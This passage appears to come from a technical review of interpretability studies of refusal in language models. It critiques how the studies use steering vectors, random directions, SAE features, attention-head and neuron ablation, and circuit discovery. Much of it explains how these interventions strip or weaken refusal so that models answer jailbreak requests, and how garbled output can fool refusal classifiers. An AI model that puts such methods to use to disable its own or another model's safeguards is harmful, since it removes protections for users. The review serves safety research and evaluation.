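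Templates made the effects much larger. With a template that dictates the answer's first sentence, ASR in Qwen 14B shifted by an average of 20.6 points. Across all conditions, the largest rise was 57 points and the largest fall was 50. Vectors for sycophancy and openness generally raised ASR, while vectors for coordinating with other AIs and for opposing LGBTQ rights lowered it.

The checks for general damage are weak. Li and colleagues tested three of the nine vectors on two knowledge benchmarks, MMLU and TriviaQA, and concluded that the models kept their abilities. But each Qwen model's TriviaQA score was the same to one decimal place under every vector. An intervention strong enough to change refusals should have changed at least a few answers, so the steering may not have been active during that test. Gemma scored 22.0% on MMLU with or without steering, which is below the 25% expected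 from guessing. The paper also reports no results for random vectors of equal length.

### Random directions, brand identity and JSON

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, did test random vectors, though in other models. They drew 1,000 random directions and scaled them relative to the average length of the activations at the chosen layer. At twice that length, Llama 3 8B complied with 17% of JailbreakBench requests on average. At 1.5 times that length, Qwen 2.5 7B complied with 10%.

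These vectors disrupt the model severely. A 2026 revision of the paper used weaker vectors, chosen to preserve MMLU scores, and harmful answers averaged 4.6% for Llama 3.1 8B and 3.8% for Qwen 2.5 7B. Garbled text can't explain much of this, because the judge was told to count incoherent answers as safe, and people agreed with 94 of the 100 harmful verdicts they checked.

Korznikov and colleagues also steered Llama 3.1 8B with 1,000 SAE features, which gave an average compliance rate of 11%. The most effective feature, labelled "brand identity", made the model comply with 49 of the 100 requests. A feature that worked on one request was often barely more likely than other features to work on another request.

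In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) studied two vectors that a developer might add to make a product more useful. One makes the model more compliant, and the other makes it answer in JSON, a structured data format. They report that both made models easier to jailbreak. The compliance vector doesn't test discriminant validity, because the researchers built it by contrasting refusals with compliant answers. The JSON vector is a better test, but it may also interfere with refusal. It makes the answer open with a brace instead of an apology, so it could block the usual wording of a refusal without changing how the model assesses the request.

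Li and Kasneci found that even a steering vector for shorter answers raised the attack success rate on Qwen 2.5 7B by 8.0 points on average across seven conditions, six of them jailbreaks. The effect varied by jailbreak, with a rise of 26.1 points under one and a fall of 20.9 under another.

### General disturbance or overlap with refusal

Refusal may be fragile enough for general damage to weaken it, which is the rival explanation already raised for head H. The vectors may also be more related to refusal than they look. If a sycophancy vector points partly against the refusal direction, adding it pushes the model away from refusing, and the resulting rise in ASR supports the refusal direction as an explanation.

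Li and colleagues favour overlap. For each vector, they calculated its cosine with the refusal direction and compared this with

slope = (ASR at multiplier 1.5 − ASR at multiplier −1.5) / 3

With the template that dictates the first sentence, the correlation between cosine and slope was −0.92 to −0.95 in five of the six models. Vectors raised ASR when they pointed against refusal and lowered it when they pointed along it. In Qwen 3B the correlation was 0.15, but the vectors changed ASR by only 1.4 points on average, so there was little effect to predict. Without a template, the correlations ranged from −0.78 to −0.96. Each correlation is based on nine vectors, so a value of −0.93 has a 95% interval from about −0.70 to −0.99. Overlap clearly predicts the direction of the effect, whereas general fragility alone would not predict that some vectors make a model safer.

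The slope can't show whether disturbance matters too, however, because any effect that both signs of a vector share cancels out in the subtraction. Li and Kasneci report a case of this in Llama 3.1 8B. Under a template that forbids apologies, steering towards power-seeking raised ASR by 21.0 points and steering away from it raised ASR by 20.7. The slope is 0.1, as if the vector did nothing. Splitting the effect in two avoids the problem:

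directional effect = (rise at +m − rise at −m) / 2

shared effect = (rise at +m + rise at −m) / 2

For the power-seeking vector in Llama, the directional effect is about 0 and the shared effect about 21 points. In Qwen 2.5 7B, under the same template, ASR averaged over three vectors rose 27.3 points in one direction and fell 17.0 in the other, so the directional effect is about 22 points and the shared effect about 5. Overlap therefore fits Qwen well, while Llama 3.1 8B also shows something closer to general fragility. A floor on ASR can inflate the shared effect by preventing a fall, but it can't make ASR rise in both directions.

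Li and colleagues tested the role of this overlap more directly by subtracting from each vector its component along the refusal direction and steering with the rest. The shifts in ASR shrank by only 11% to 25%, depending on the model, whereas they should have vanished if that component were the whole cause.

Even this reduction could come partly from the vectors being shorter, since deleting a component with cosine c leaves √(1 − c²) of a vector's length. In Qwen 14B, the shortening probably explains only a small part of the reduction. The fitted line there changes by 181 points per unit of cosine, while the slope must lie between −33 and 33 points, so the cosines can hardly exceed 0.37 in absolute value. Deleting the component would then shorten a vector by at most about 7%, but the average shift under the same template fell by 16%.

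A correlation near −0.95 and a reduction of only 16% can both hold if vectors that overlap with the refusal direction also tend to overlap with other directions that affect refusal. Li and colleagues suggest this, citing the refusal cones, and add that later layers may rebuild the deleted component. Both suggestions are plausible, but they make the overlap explanation harder to refute, because someone can attribute any remaining effect to an undiscovered refusal direction.

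Li and Kasneci went looking for the missing component. For each vector, they trained a direction whose deletion would restore refusal while preserving the intended trait and avoiding extra refusals of harmless requests. These are their average ASRs, in percent, over three traits and seven conditions:

| Model | No steering | Original vector | Refusal direction deleted from vector | Trained direction deleted from vector |
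|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 24.5 | 35.0 | 33.6 | 15.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 9.0 | 26.8 | 18.8 | 7.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5 | 12.5 | 10.8 | 2.3 |

Deleting the usual refusal direction undid 13%, 45% and 15% of the rise. Deleting the trained direction undid nearly all of the rise, or more than all of it, but that direction was trained to produce this result, and the training rewarded refusal beyond the normal level. In Qwen 2.5 7B, ASR fell well below its unsteered value, so the rest of the vector must push towards refusal. The low score therefore doesn't show that the deleted component was the only cause of the original rise.

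Li and Kasneci also averaged the directions trained for three traits and removed this average from a sycophancy vector. This experiment is more informative because the average was not fitted to the vector it corrected. The vector's increase in ASR fell from 10.6 points to 4.7. Different traits therefore seem to share a component that affects refusal, although this result comes from one vector in one model.

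Random vectors should barely overlap with the refusal direction. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and a fixed one is typically about 0.016. The 30 most harmful SAE features in Korznikov and colleagues' study had an average cosine of only 0.027 with the refusal direction, so simple overlap with it is a poor explanation of their results.

But direction matters even for random vectors. When Korznikov and colleagues averaged 20 random vectors that had each worked on the same request, the average worked on other requests about four times as often as random vectors did, though not in every model. If the 20 had worked only by disturbing the model, their average, scaled back to full length, would have worked no more often than any other random vector. They must have had something in common that averaging concentrated.

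### What a matched random control has to match

A matched random control is informative only if it disturbs the model as much as the real intervention does. For a steering vector, the control needs the same length, layer and token positions. The layer matters because Korznikov and colleagues found that random vectors had much less effect in late layers than in middle ones. Positions matter because a vector added at every token disturbs the model more than one added only to the prompt. Li and colleagues describe their steering in both of these ways, so another team couldn't build an exact control from the paper.

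Removing a random direction is often too weak a control for removing a refusal direction. Suppose an activation has length 100 in 4,096 dimensions and a component of 20 along the refusal direction. Its component along a random direction would typically be only about 1.6, so removing that would change the activation less than a tenth as much. A fairer control removes a direction along which the component is also about 20 but which has no known link to refusal, such as the difference between activations on two topics of harmless request. An attention head should be compared with heads in nearby layers that have outputs of similar size, and a circuit with random subgraphs of equal size.

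Steering vectors of the same length can damage fluency by different amounts. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, steered Qwen 3.5 27B with a vector derived from retraining the model on insecure code. At strengths of 1, 2.5, 3 and 5, the model gave coherent harmful answers to 0.3%, 37.4%, 12.8% and 0% of requests. The 0% at strength 5 reflects incoherence rather than safety, since only 4 of 313 answers were coherent. Two vectors of the same length could easily fall on opposite sides of such a peak. Researchers should therefore test the control at several strengths and compare it with the real intervention both at equal length and at equal damage to ordinary text.

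Cao, Lou and colleagues also ran a more demanding control than a random vector. They repeated the whole procedure with secure code and added the new vector with the same multiplier, layers and positions. The insecure-code vector produced coherent harmful answers to 23.3% and 35.3% of requests in two test sets. The secure-code vector produced none, although 612 of its 613 answers were coherent, so not every vector made by retraining on code has this effect. But the researchers did not equalise the vectors' lengths or report them, so the secure-code vector may have been weaker. Retraining on secure code did make the model answer 9.9% and 15.0% of the requests harmfully, but adding the secure-code vector did not reproduce this.

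The control should also go through the same selection as the refusal direction. If researchers choose the best of 400 candidate refusal directions, comparing it with an average random direction favours the refusal direction. They should choose the best of 400 random directions using the same requests, then test both chosen directions on new ones. The gap between the average SAE feature and the best one, 11 requests against 49, shows how large this advantage could be.

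In the earlier example, ablating head H raised ASR from 2% to 60%, or 58 points. Suppose that, as a control, ablating each of 20 matched random heads raises it by 20 points on average, to 22%. The effect specific to H is then 58 − 20 = 38 points, about two thirds of the original effect. In log-odds, ablating H raises ASR by 4.30, and subtracting the control's 2.63 leaves 1.67, or 39% of the original effect. Subtracting the control assumes that general damage and the loss of H's own contribution are additive on the chosen scale.

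The spread among the controls matters as much as their average. If all 20 random heads give rises between 15 and 25 points, H's 58-point rise clearly stands out. If 16 of them give 10 points and four give 60, the average is still 20, but four random heads have produced a larger rise than H. The chance of a 58-point rise if the claim is false is then about 0.2, and with the other numbers from the earlier example unchanged, confidence moves from 50% to only 82%. When no control comes close to H, a cautious estimate of that chance is 1 in 21, which gives about the 95% confidence reached earlier. Much higher confidence would require more than 20 controls.

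## Refusal located in attention heads, neurons and sparse features

A matched control can show that ablating one component raises ASR more than ablating others, but it can't show which step of refusal that component performs. A component that produces refusal should also be active when the model refuses, and activating it should cause a refusal. Studies that trace refusal to particular heads, neurons or SAE features seldom test all of this.

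### Safety heads in Llama-2

The best-known claim about attention heads comes from *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2024). Ablating a single head in Llama-2 7B raised average ASR over three sets of harmful requests from 0.04 to 0.64. In Vicuna 7B, a chat model built on the same base model, ablating one head raised it from 0.27 to 0.55.

Zhou and colleagues selected a head separately for each request. They measured how much removing each head changed the model's output probabilities, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the probabilities stay the same and positive otherwise. They then ablated the head with the largest divergence and let the model write up to 128 tokens. The divergence doesn't show the direction of the change, so a head can score highly whether removing it pushes the model towards compliance, nonsense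 or a differently worded refusal. Zhou and colleagues assumed that a move away from the usual refusal is a move towards compliance.

They counted an answer as a success if it contained none of about 40 phrases. The list includes "However", "In fact" and "crime", so many compliant answers would count as failures. A fluent answer to some other question could also count as a success. After reading the ablated models' answers, they added phrases that had become more common and counted very short or repetitive answers as failures. These changes can only lower ASR, so garbled text probably explains little of the 0.64. But the score doesn't measure how harmful the answers were.

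Choosing a new head for each request could have inflated the result, but it mattered little. Zhou and colleagues also chose heads once for a whole set of requests, according to how much their loss changed the model's final activations. The method of ablation mattered far more. One method makes a head give equal weight to all earlier tokens, and the other shrinks the head's output almost to zero. The table shows the change in ASR in Llama-2 7B after ablating one head:

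| Head chosen | Test set | Attention evened out | Output shrunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once for the whole set | MaliciousInstruct | +0.63 | +0.01 |
| Once for the whole set | JailbreakBench | +0.58 | −0.01 |
| Separately for each request | MaliciousInstruct | +0.66 | +0.07 |
| Separately for each request | JailbreakBench | +0.62 | +0.03 |

The two columns mostly describe different heads, because Zhou and colleagues chose heads separately with each method and the two top-ten lists hardly overlapped. They conclude that the important heads extract information the model needs to notice harm. Spoofing would explain the table equally well. A head with evened-out attention still writes to the residual stream, but it writes a blend of the whole prompt, which later layers may misread. Shrinking the output of the head that gave +0.63 would help decide between the two explanations. If ASR stayed near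 its baseline, the model could refuse without that head, and the misleading blend would be breaking refusal.

The methods' results differed less in Vicuna. Evening out the attention of one head chosen for the whole set raised ASR by 0.13 and 0.24, and shrinking its output raised ASR by 0.11 and 0.16. Shrinking also had more effect in Llama-2 when Zhou and colleagues applied it to five heads per request, raising ASR by 0.28 and 0.44.

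General damage probably doesn't explain the large effect in Llama-2, because Zhou and colleagues ablated each of the 1,024 heads separately, a thorough matched control, and most of the ablations made a negligible difference. But another experiment suggests that the heads supply information that other parts of the model use to refuse. When they replaced the chat model's attention parameters with those of its base model, which had received no safety training, the chat model remained almost as safe. Most of what the model learned about refusing from safety training must therefore lie outside the attention heads, or at least have a substitute outside them.

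The effect also shrank with Meta's official chat format and a one-line system prompt. The intact model then answered none of the harmful requests, and ablation raised ASR to just over 0.3. Zhou and colleagues argue that researchers looking for safety parameters should leave system prompts out because they add a separate layer of protection. Leaving them out is a sensible way to isolate the head's contribution, but it means that the 0.64 figure reflects the head's importance in a bare question-and-answer format.

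### Later searches for refusal heads

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, ranked heads by how far their outputs extend along the refusal direction. Their critical heads are mainly in the middle and late layers, whereas Zhou and colleagues found theirs in early layers. Both findings could be right, because an early head may pass on information about the request and a late head may help produce the refusal. A researcher who disables either could call it a safety head.

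Huang and colleagues then tried to spread refusal over more heads. They retrained four chat models, switching off a random half of the heads whenever a training example was a harmful request. In the retrained models, harmful output rose much more slowly as more heads were ablated. The success rates of several jailbreaks fell from between 38% and 100% to between 0% and 21%, and the models refused harmless requests about as often as before. Two models can therefore refuse plain harmful requests equally reliably even if one depends much more on a few heads than the other.

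The slower rise could also mean that the ranking no longer identifies the heads that matter. Ablating equal numbers of random heads in the retrained models would test this. If ablating the top-ranked heads still weakened refusal more than ablating random ones, the ranking would still be informative, and the case that refusal is really spread across more heads would be stronger.

Ablating many heads creates a problem for the score as well. Qwen 7B said it wasn't sure what the user meant in response to 4% of requests with 100 heads removed and 46% with 200 removed. A judge of harm would mark these answers as safe, and a list of refusal phrases would count them as refusals because they begin with an apology. Either score would suggest that the model had become safe again, but Huang and colleagues think it had become confused.

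Other attempts to remove refusal through attention heads have failed. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, found no head whose removal selectively ended refusal, that is, replaced it with coherent compliance without making the model worse at handling harmless requests. *Attention Is Where You Attack* (2026) reports that removing up to 20 supposed safety heads reversed at most one refusal in each of three models. These results agree with the right-hand column of the table above, where removing one head's output changed ASR by at most 0.07, though they seem to contradict the jump from 0.04 to 0.64. The models and heads differ, so the agreement is only suggestive, but it fits a model with enough redundancy to compensate for a head's missing output but not for its misleading output.

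Some heads suppress refusal. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) identified such heads in models that write out their reasoning before answering, and ablating 3% of these heads cut harmful outputs to below 10%. Ablating a group that contains both heads that promote refusal and heads that suppress it could therefore have no net effect on ASR, even if every head in the group affected refusal.

A team could test whether a head produces refusal by copying the head's output from runs on harmful requests into runs on harmless ones. If the model then refused, the output would carry a signal that can trigger refusal. The team could also ablate the head and probe the activations at the end of the request for harmfulness. If the probe failed, the head would probably be helping the model recognise harm. If the probe still worked but the activations no longer had a component along the refusal direction,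 the head would act closer to the decision to refuse.

### Less refusal without much more harm

*Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* makes a similar claim about neurons. The researchers compared MLP activations on harmful and harmless prompts, selected the 0.1% that differed most, and set them to zero. They then counted refusals of 100 JailbreakBench requests by keyword. A second experiment in the same paper measured the intact models again (all figures in percent):

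| Model | Refusal, intact | Refusal, ablated | Fall in points | Refusal, intact, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 90 | 34 | 56 | 43 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 84 | 47 | 37 | 58 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90 | 34 | 56 | 89 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 86 | 18 | 68 | 73 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 93 | 12 | 81 | 97 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 90 | 58 | 32 | 93 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 87 | 2 | 85 | 83 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 78 | 8 | 70 | 66 |

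The prompts, the generation settings or the scoring must have differed between the two experiments, because the intact models had different baselines. The paper attributes this to the smaller set of examples used to find neurons in the second experiment, but that set could not have affected models with no neurons ablated. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain. Llama 1B and Llama 8B both fell by 56 points in the first experiment, but by 23 and 84 points in the second.

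As mentioned earlier, the same ablation raised a language-model judge's harm scores by only 6% on average in the Llama models and 31% in the Qwen models. Suppose that these are points on a scale from 0 to 1, that refusals score 0, and that the other answers didn't change. Then

rise in average harm score = fall in refusal × average harm score of the newly unrefused answers

Refusal fell by 54 points on average in the Llama models, so their answers to prompts they stopped refusing would score only 0.06 / 0.54, or about 0.11. In the Qwen models, where refusal fell by 67 points, the figure is 0.31 / 0.67, or about 0.46. If the percentages are relative to the starting scores, these answers were even less harmful.

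This gap doesn't by itself show a lack of convergent validity, since a correlation ignores differences in scale. Checking whether the two scores rise and fall together would require a harm score for each of the eight models, but the paper gives only an average for each family. The averages do show that the refusal rate can't stand in for harmful compliance, because a one-point drop in refusal comes with about four times as much added harm in Qwen as in Llama.

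The low score in Llama has several possible explanations. The models may have given evasive or harmless answers instead of refusing, or may have tried to help but done it badly. The judge, Llama 3.3 70B, may also have lowered the score, since it found less compliance than several other graders in Bin Safi's comparison. Or the neurons may control how a model words its refusals more than whether it refuses. Sorting the answers into refusal, evasion, compliance and incoherent text would distinguish some of these explanations.

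Harmless requests that the model wrongly refuses before ablation offer a cleaner test, because the model is usually capable of answering them. If ablation removes the decision to refuse, the model should answer them well, but if it removes only the usual refusal phrases, the model should still refuse using different wording.

### What the neuron study leaves uncontrolled

The study compares the neurons it found in chat models with those found in base models, where the same ablation hardly changed refusal. But seven of the eight base models refused only 2% to 20% of requests, so their refusal rates had little room to fall. In the eighth, Qwen 72B, refusal fell from 35% to 21%. The paper reports no matched random control for the neurons in the chat models.

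The location of refusal neurons isn't specific to refusal either. In the Llama 1B chat model, 87% of the top 200 refusal neurons lay in the last three layers, but so did 86.5% of those found for naming capital cities and 82.5% of those for matching verbs to their subjects. Late layers seem to contain neurons that distinguish many kinds of prompt.

The paper does report some checks for damage. The ablated models repeated themselves very little, and their accuracy on a knowledge test changed by no more than one point. The repetition check also caught degenerate text that Qwen 1.5B and Qwen 72B produced under a steering vector tested for comparison at full strength. The keyword classifier had counted this text as refusals, giving refusal rates of 100% and 98%. Garbled text can therefore hide a loss of refusal from a keyword classifier, while with a judge like Llama Guard it can create a false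 success.

*Tripwire* (2026) objects that earlier methods of selecting safety neurons don't control the share of false positives and don't separate neurons specific to safety from those that matter for the model's behavior in general. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) addresses the second objection by excluding neurons that are also important on harmless prompts. It then retrained models to refuse in more than one way and ablated their safety neurons. ASR rose less than in the original models, but accuracy on harmless tasks fell more. The smaller rise might mean that refusal had become more redundant, or that the neurons selected in the retrained models were less specific to safety. ASR alone would not have revealed the second possibility.

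### Neurons that change the wording of a refusal

*Perturbation Probing* (Liu, Li and Wu, 2026) identified neurons that mainly affect how a model refuses. Ablating about 50 of them changed the form of the response on 80% of 520 AdvBench requests, but the model gave harmful content in only three cases, each with a disclaimer. Counting responses without a standard refusal sentence could have given an attack success rate of up to 80%, while counting harmful answers would have given 0.6%.

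Liu and colleagues had selected the neurons by their influence on the first word of the answer:

F = average score of words that open a refusal − average score of words that open a compliant answer

A positive F means that a refusal is the more likely opening. In a Qwen model, ablation reduced F by 61%, a large effect on an internal measure. But F remained positive on average, so the result is consistent with the model still refusing in different words. In a Gemma model, the ablation had no effect on F.

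The choice of refusal word also affects which neurons the method finds. When Liu and colleagues replaced their refusal word with an entirely different one, only 30% of the selected neurons stayed the same. They consider this correct, since a different word defines a different target. But if the neurons produced the decision to refuse, most of them should matter however the refusal begins.

Their validation procedure is still more demanding than most. Ablation tests whether F falls without the neurons. Patching copies the neurons' activations from a harmful prompt into a harmless one to see whether a refusal appears. Restoration scrambles some letters in a harmful request, which lowers F, then restores the neurons' original values to see whether F recovers. Passing all three tests would be good evidence that the neurons control F. To support a claim about refusal, the same tests would have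 to produce complete answers, each classified by whether the model declined and whether it gave the harmful content.

### Behaviour that returns after a feature intervention

SAE features look like better candidates than neurons because each should correspond to one concept. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (2025) describes the usual test, which sets chosen features to zero when rebuilding the activations. An SAE never rebuilds them perfectly, however. If h is the original activation and ĥ is the version rebuilt from features, then

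h = ĥ + e

where e is everything the features fail to capture. A researcher who passes on only ĥ also deletes e, which could change refusal for reasons unrelated to the chosen features. Adding e back avoids that problem, but then the intervention leaves any part of refusal contained in e untouched.

Cui, Shen and Yang (2026), in *SAE Interventions are Unreliable*, kept the SAE's reconstruction error, e, when they intervened on a model's activations. They held a set of refusal features at a high value, which made the model refuse requests it had previously answered. They then looked for small additional changes to the activations that would restore the answers while the refusal features stayed close to their imposed values. These changes removed the refusal for 23 of 24 AdvBench requests. Most of the recovery came from changes to e, while changes to the other SAE features had only a weak effect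 on their own.

The figure of 23 overstates how many of the original answers returned. Only 15 of the 24 new answers resembled the model's original answers, and an automatic check of the opening words classed four as partial refusals. On HarmBench requests, refusal disappeared in all 43 cases, but only 19 answers resembled the originals. Scoring by the absence of refusal again gives a much higher result than scoring by what the model wrote.

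Cui and colleagues distinguish a causal handle, which changes a behaviour when someone manipulates it, from a complete bottleneck, which the behaviour can't occur without. Their features are handles, not bottlenecks. But the search could use any small change that worked, so it can't show which mechanism the model normally uses. The same limit applied to the optimised refusal directions.

### Feature sets and measures that share a name

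Cui and colleagues also compared two sets of supposed refusal features, each found by a different method, on the same 520 AdvBench requests. Raising one set led to 203 refusals and raising the other led to 48. If both methods had found the features that produce refusal, these counts should have been closer.

Even the figure of 203 overstates the first set's effect. Cui and colleagues kept a request for their main test only if the unaltered model had neither refused nor opened with a cautionary phrase, and only 24 of the 203 met this condition. The second set had two such cases, but in both the unaltered model had produced repeated punctuation or words, which the phrase detector accepted as an ordinary answer because it contained no refusal. That leaves no clear case in which the second set turned a usable answer into a refusal.

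Many SAE features are almost never active, and removing them does nothing, so a random control has to match the chosen features in more than number. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026), which studies how language models learn tasks from examples in a prompt, uses random controls that also match the chosen features in how often and how strongly they are active. On one task, ablating nine chosen features cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while ablating matched random sets left it at 93.6% on average. A refusal study could use the same design and measure compliance with harmful requests and accuracy on harmless ones.

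DeLeeuw (2026), in *BioRefusalAudit*, used SAE features to measure refusal without intervening. The aim was to detect shallow refusals, in which a model declines while features associated with hazards remain active. DeLeeuw grouped features into five categories, such as refusal, hedging and hazardous vocabulary, and compared their activity with what the model's answer would predict:

D = 1 − cos(observed feature activity, activity predicted from the answer)

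A low D means that the features and the answer match. In Gemma 2 2B, D was 1.29 standard deviations higher for hazardous biology prompts than for harmless ones, but DeLeeuw had fitted the prediction to the same prompts. On new prompts with different framing, hazardous prompts scored 0.97 standard deviations lower than harmless ones. Because the difference changes sign with the framing, D can't support a claim about how deep a refusal goes.

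There was also little refusal to measure, because Gemma 2 refused none of the 75 original prompts and always hedged on the hazardous ones. DeLeeuw corrected 29 labels that had wrongly recorded refusals but reports that the D values did not change, even though the label is one of D's two inputs. The features called "refusal" were active in 82 of 100 harmless biology prompts that the model answered, so DeLeeuw suggests they may respond to biology rather than to danger. DeLeeuw built the audit over a hackathon weekend and presents the results as preliminary.

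Features count as producing refusal only if their activity separates requests that the model refuses from equally harmful ones that it answers, including requests with new framing. Raising the features should make the model refuse requests it otherwise answers well, and lowering them should lead to coherent answers. The leftover part e needs a separate test, such as copying it from a run in which the model complies into one in which it refuses, while leaving the features unchanged. If the refusal disappeared, the features would not be enough to maintain it.

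## Refusal traced as a circuit, and whether the circuit survives new prompts

A circuit includes the connections between its parts, unlike a list of heads, neurons or features. In a transformer, a connection, or edge, exists when one component reads what an earlier one wrote to the residual stream. Even GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, so researchers usually search for circuits automatically.

### How circuit discovery works

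The search for a circuit starts from two runs of the model. The model shows the behaviour in the clean run but not in the corrupted run, because the researcher has changed the prompt or the activations. For refusal, the clean run might use a harmful request and the corrupted run a harmless request with similar wording. The researcher also chooses a metric M, such as the log-odds that the answer opens with a refusal.

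Each edge then gets a score. The exact score is the change in M after activation patching on that edge alone, which takes a separate run for every edge and every prompt. Attribution patching, as Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, explain, approximates all the scores at once from gradients:

score of an edge ≈ (its clean value − its corrupted value) × (rate at which M changes with that value)

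The rate is exact only for tiny changes, so a popular refinement called EAP-IG averages it over several points between the two runs. The researcher averages the scores over many prompts, keeps the edges with the largest scores and prunes the rest. Some versions also require every remaining edge to lie on a complete path from input to output.

The last step tests the circuit. In one test, only the circuit's edges carry clean values and all others carry corrupted ones. The other test reverses this, which ablates the circuit:

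faithfulness = (M with only the circuit clean − M corrupted) / (M clean − M corrupted)

necessity = (M clean − M with the circuit ablated) / (M clean − M corrupted)

These scores measure performance relative to the corrupted run, whereas Barez and colleagues measured it from zero. The same circuit can therefore score differently if the researcher corrupts the model differently.

### Two circuits for refusal in one model

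Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, searched for refusal circuits in Qwen 2.5 7B. Their clean and corrupted runs used the same harmful request, but the corrupted run had the refusal direction projected out. Average refusal log-odds were 4.9 in the clean run and −12.6 in the corrupted one. They call a circuit faithful if it recovers at least 85% of this difference, or log-odds of at least about 2.3.

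They compared two ways of searching. Direct discovery looks for edges all the way from input to output. Two-stage discovery splits the model at layer 15, where they measured the refusal direction. It finds 699 edges that rebuild the activations' component along that direction, and another 10,000 that turn the state at layer 15 into a refusal. The table compares the combined circuit with the 10,699 highest-scoring edges from direct discovery, on 64 prompts that neither search had used:

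| Measure | Two-stage | Direct |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 85.6% | 71.1% |
| Refusal with only the circuit clean | 90.6% | 51.6% |
| Refusal with the circuit ablated | 3.1% | 6.3% |

WildGuard labelled the refusals, so these figures are refusal rates, not attack success rates (ASRs). When only each circuit's own edges were kept clean, the two-stage circuit preserved 39.1 points more refusal than the direct circuit (95% interval 26.6 to 51.6). Disabling each circuit reduced refusal by similar amounts, so a researcher who ran only that test would have rated the two about equally.

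The 39-point gap in refusals partly reflects the direct circuit's average log-odds. If the log-odds above also apply to this comparison, the direct circuit's faithfulness of 71.1% corresponds to average log-odds of −0.1, almost exactly the point at which refusing and complying are equally likely, while faithfulness of 85.6% corresponds to 2.4. Near that point, a moderate difference in faithfulness can produce a large difference in refusals.

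The direct circuit may also have been put at a disadvantage because its edges did not have to form complete paths, while the 699 edges in the first half of the two-stage circuit did. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu regard this as an advantage for direct discovery, because it leaves the search freer. But Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues found in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) that the highest-scoring edges can fail to connect. On a copying task, circuits built from the highest-scoring edges recovered only 2–15% of the accuracy of models above 160 million parameters, while equally large circuits from a method that prunes edges one by one recovered 79–99%. So some of the 39 points may come from requiring complete paths rather than from splitting the search at the refusal direction.

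A connected direct circuit needed 21,605 edges to reach similar faithfulness. When Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu let the model write full answers with only this circuit clean, it refused 12 of 16 prompts, or 75%. The exact 95% interval runs from the true rate at which 12 or more refusals would have a probability of 2.5% to the rate at which 12 or fewer would:

- at 47.6%, the chance of 12 or more refusals in 16 is 2.5%
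- at 92.7%, the chance of 12 or fewer is 2.5%

The interval of about 48% to 93% contains both the 51.6% and the 90.6% in the table, so the test can't show whether the larger connected circuit retains refusal as well as the two-stage circuit does.

The intact model's baseline refusal rate after projection also varied, falling to 6.3% in one experiment, 31.3% in the comparison above and 0% in the 16-prompt test. If the true rate were 31.3%, the chance of no refusals in 16 prompts would be about 0.3%, so the experiments probably differed in more than the prompts sampled. The 39-point difference doesn't depend on this baseline, but the share of refusal that each circuit "retains" does, because it is calculated relative to the baseline.

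### What the random subgraphs rule out

Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu used matched random controls for two related circuits. Ablating the 3,000 edges most important for rebuilding the refusal direction lowered refusal log-odds from 4.9 to −9.7, while ablating three random sets of the same size left them between 4.55 and 4.70. In another experiment, steering against refusal cut the refusal rate from 98.4% to 3.1%. The rate was 9.4% when the steering could spread only through 8,000 chosen edges, but stayed at 98.4% when it could spread only through a random set of that size.

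These controls rule out that any few thousand edges would work. But 3,000 edges are about 1% of the candidates, and the values of most edges probably change little between the two runs. A stricter control would use edges whose values change just as much but which matter for some other behaviour.

The choice of corrupted run also limits the conclusion. When Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu ablated the 3,000 edges and restored only the component along the refusal direction at layer 15, 94.2% of the lost log-odds returned. The ablation had filled those edges with values from a run without that direction, so a large recovery was likely. For sycophancy, they also used a more natural contrast between an instruction to flatter and an instruction not to. In that test, replacing only the component along the sycophancy direction removed 29.7% of the difference, while replacing the whole state at that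 layer removed 80.8%. Refusal may behave differently, but a corrupted run based on harmless requests could give its direction a smaller role too. They say that their refusal circuit shows how the model recovers from projection, which may not be how a harmful request ordinarily leads to refusal.

### Pruning a mechanism by the ASR it loses

Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, used attack success rate (ASR) both to search for the mechanism and to test it. They treated each layer's attention and MLP as whole components and projected the refusal direction out of their outputs. After using activations to narrow the set of components, they left each remaining one out of the intervention in turn and measured how much ASR fell. They permanently dropped the component whose omission lowered ASR the least, and repeated this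 until any further omission would have lowered ASR by more than 5 points.

Repeating the process matters because the components are redundant. In the first round, leaving out any single component hardly changed ASR, so a researcher who stopped there might have concluded that none of them mattered. The final sets contained 28–48% of the components before the chosen layer. Intervening on these sets gave 88–101% of the ASR that Siu and colleagues obtained by removing the direction from the residual stream at that layer.

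Intervening only on the discarded components gave an ASR of 1.6% in Gemma 2 2B and 3.3% in Phi-4 Mini, but 17.8% in Mistral Small 3.2 and 34.6% in Qwen3 4B. Siu and colleagues treat this contrast as strong validation. The comparison is a less demanding test than a matched random control, because the discarded components are the ones pruning found least useful. Testing random sets of the same size as the final set would show how unusual the final set is.

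ASR also did not reflect a large difference in damage to the model's accuracy. In Phi-4 Mini, intervening on every component before the chosen layer lowered accuracy by 22.4 points on a knowledge test and 28.1 points on school mathematics. The pruned intervention lowered accuracy by only 2.0 and 1.4 points, with nearly the same ASR. The pruned intervention was also limited to about half the dimensions of the residual stream, so either the pruning or this limit could explain the smaller drops.

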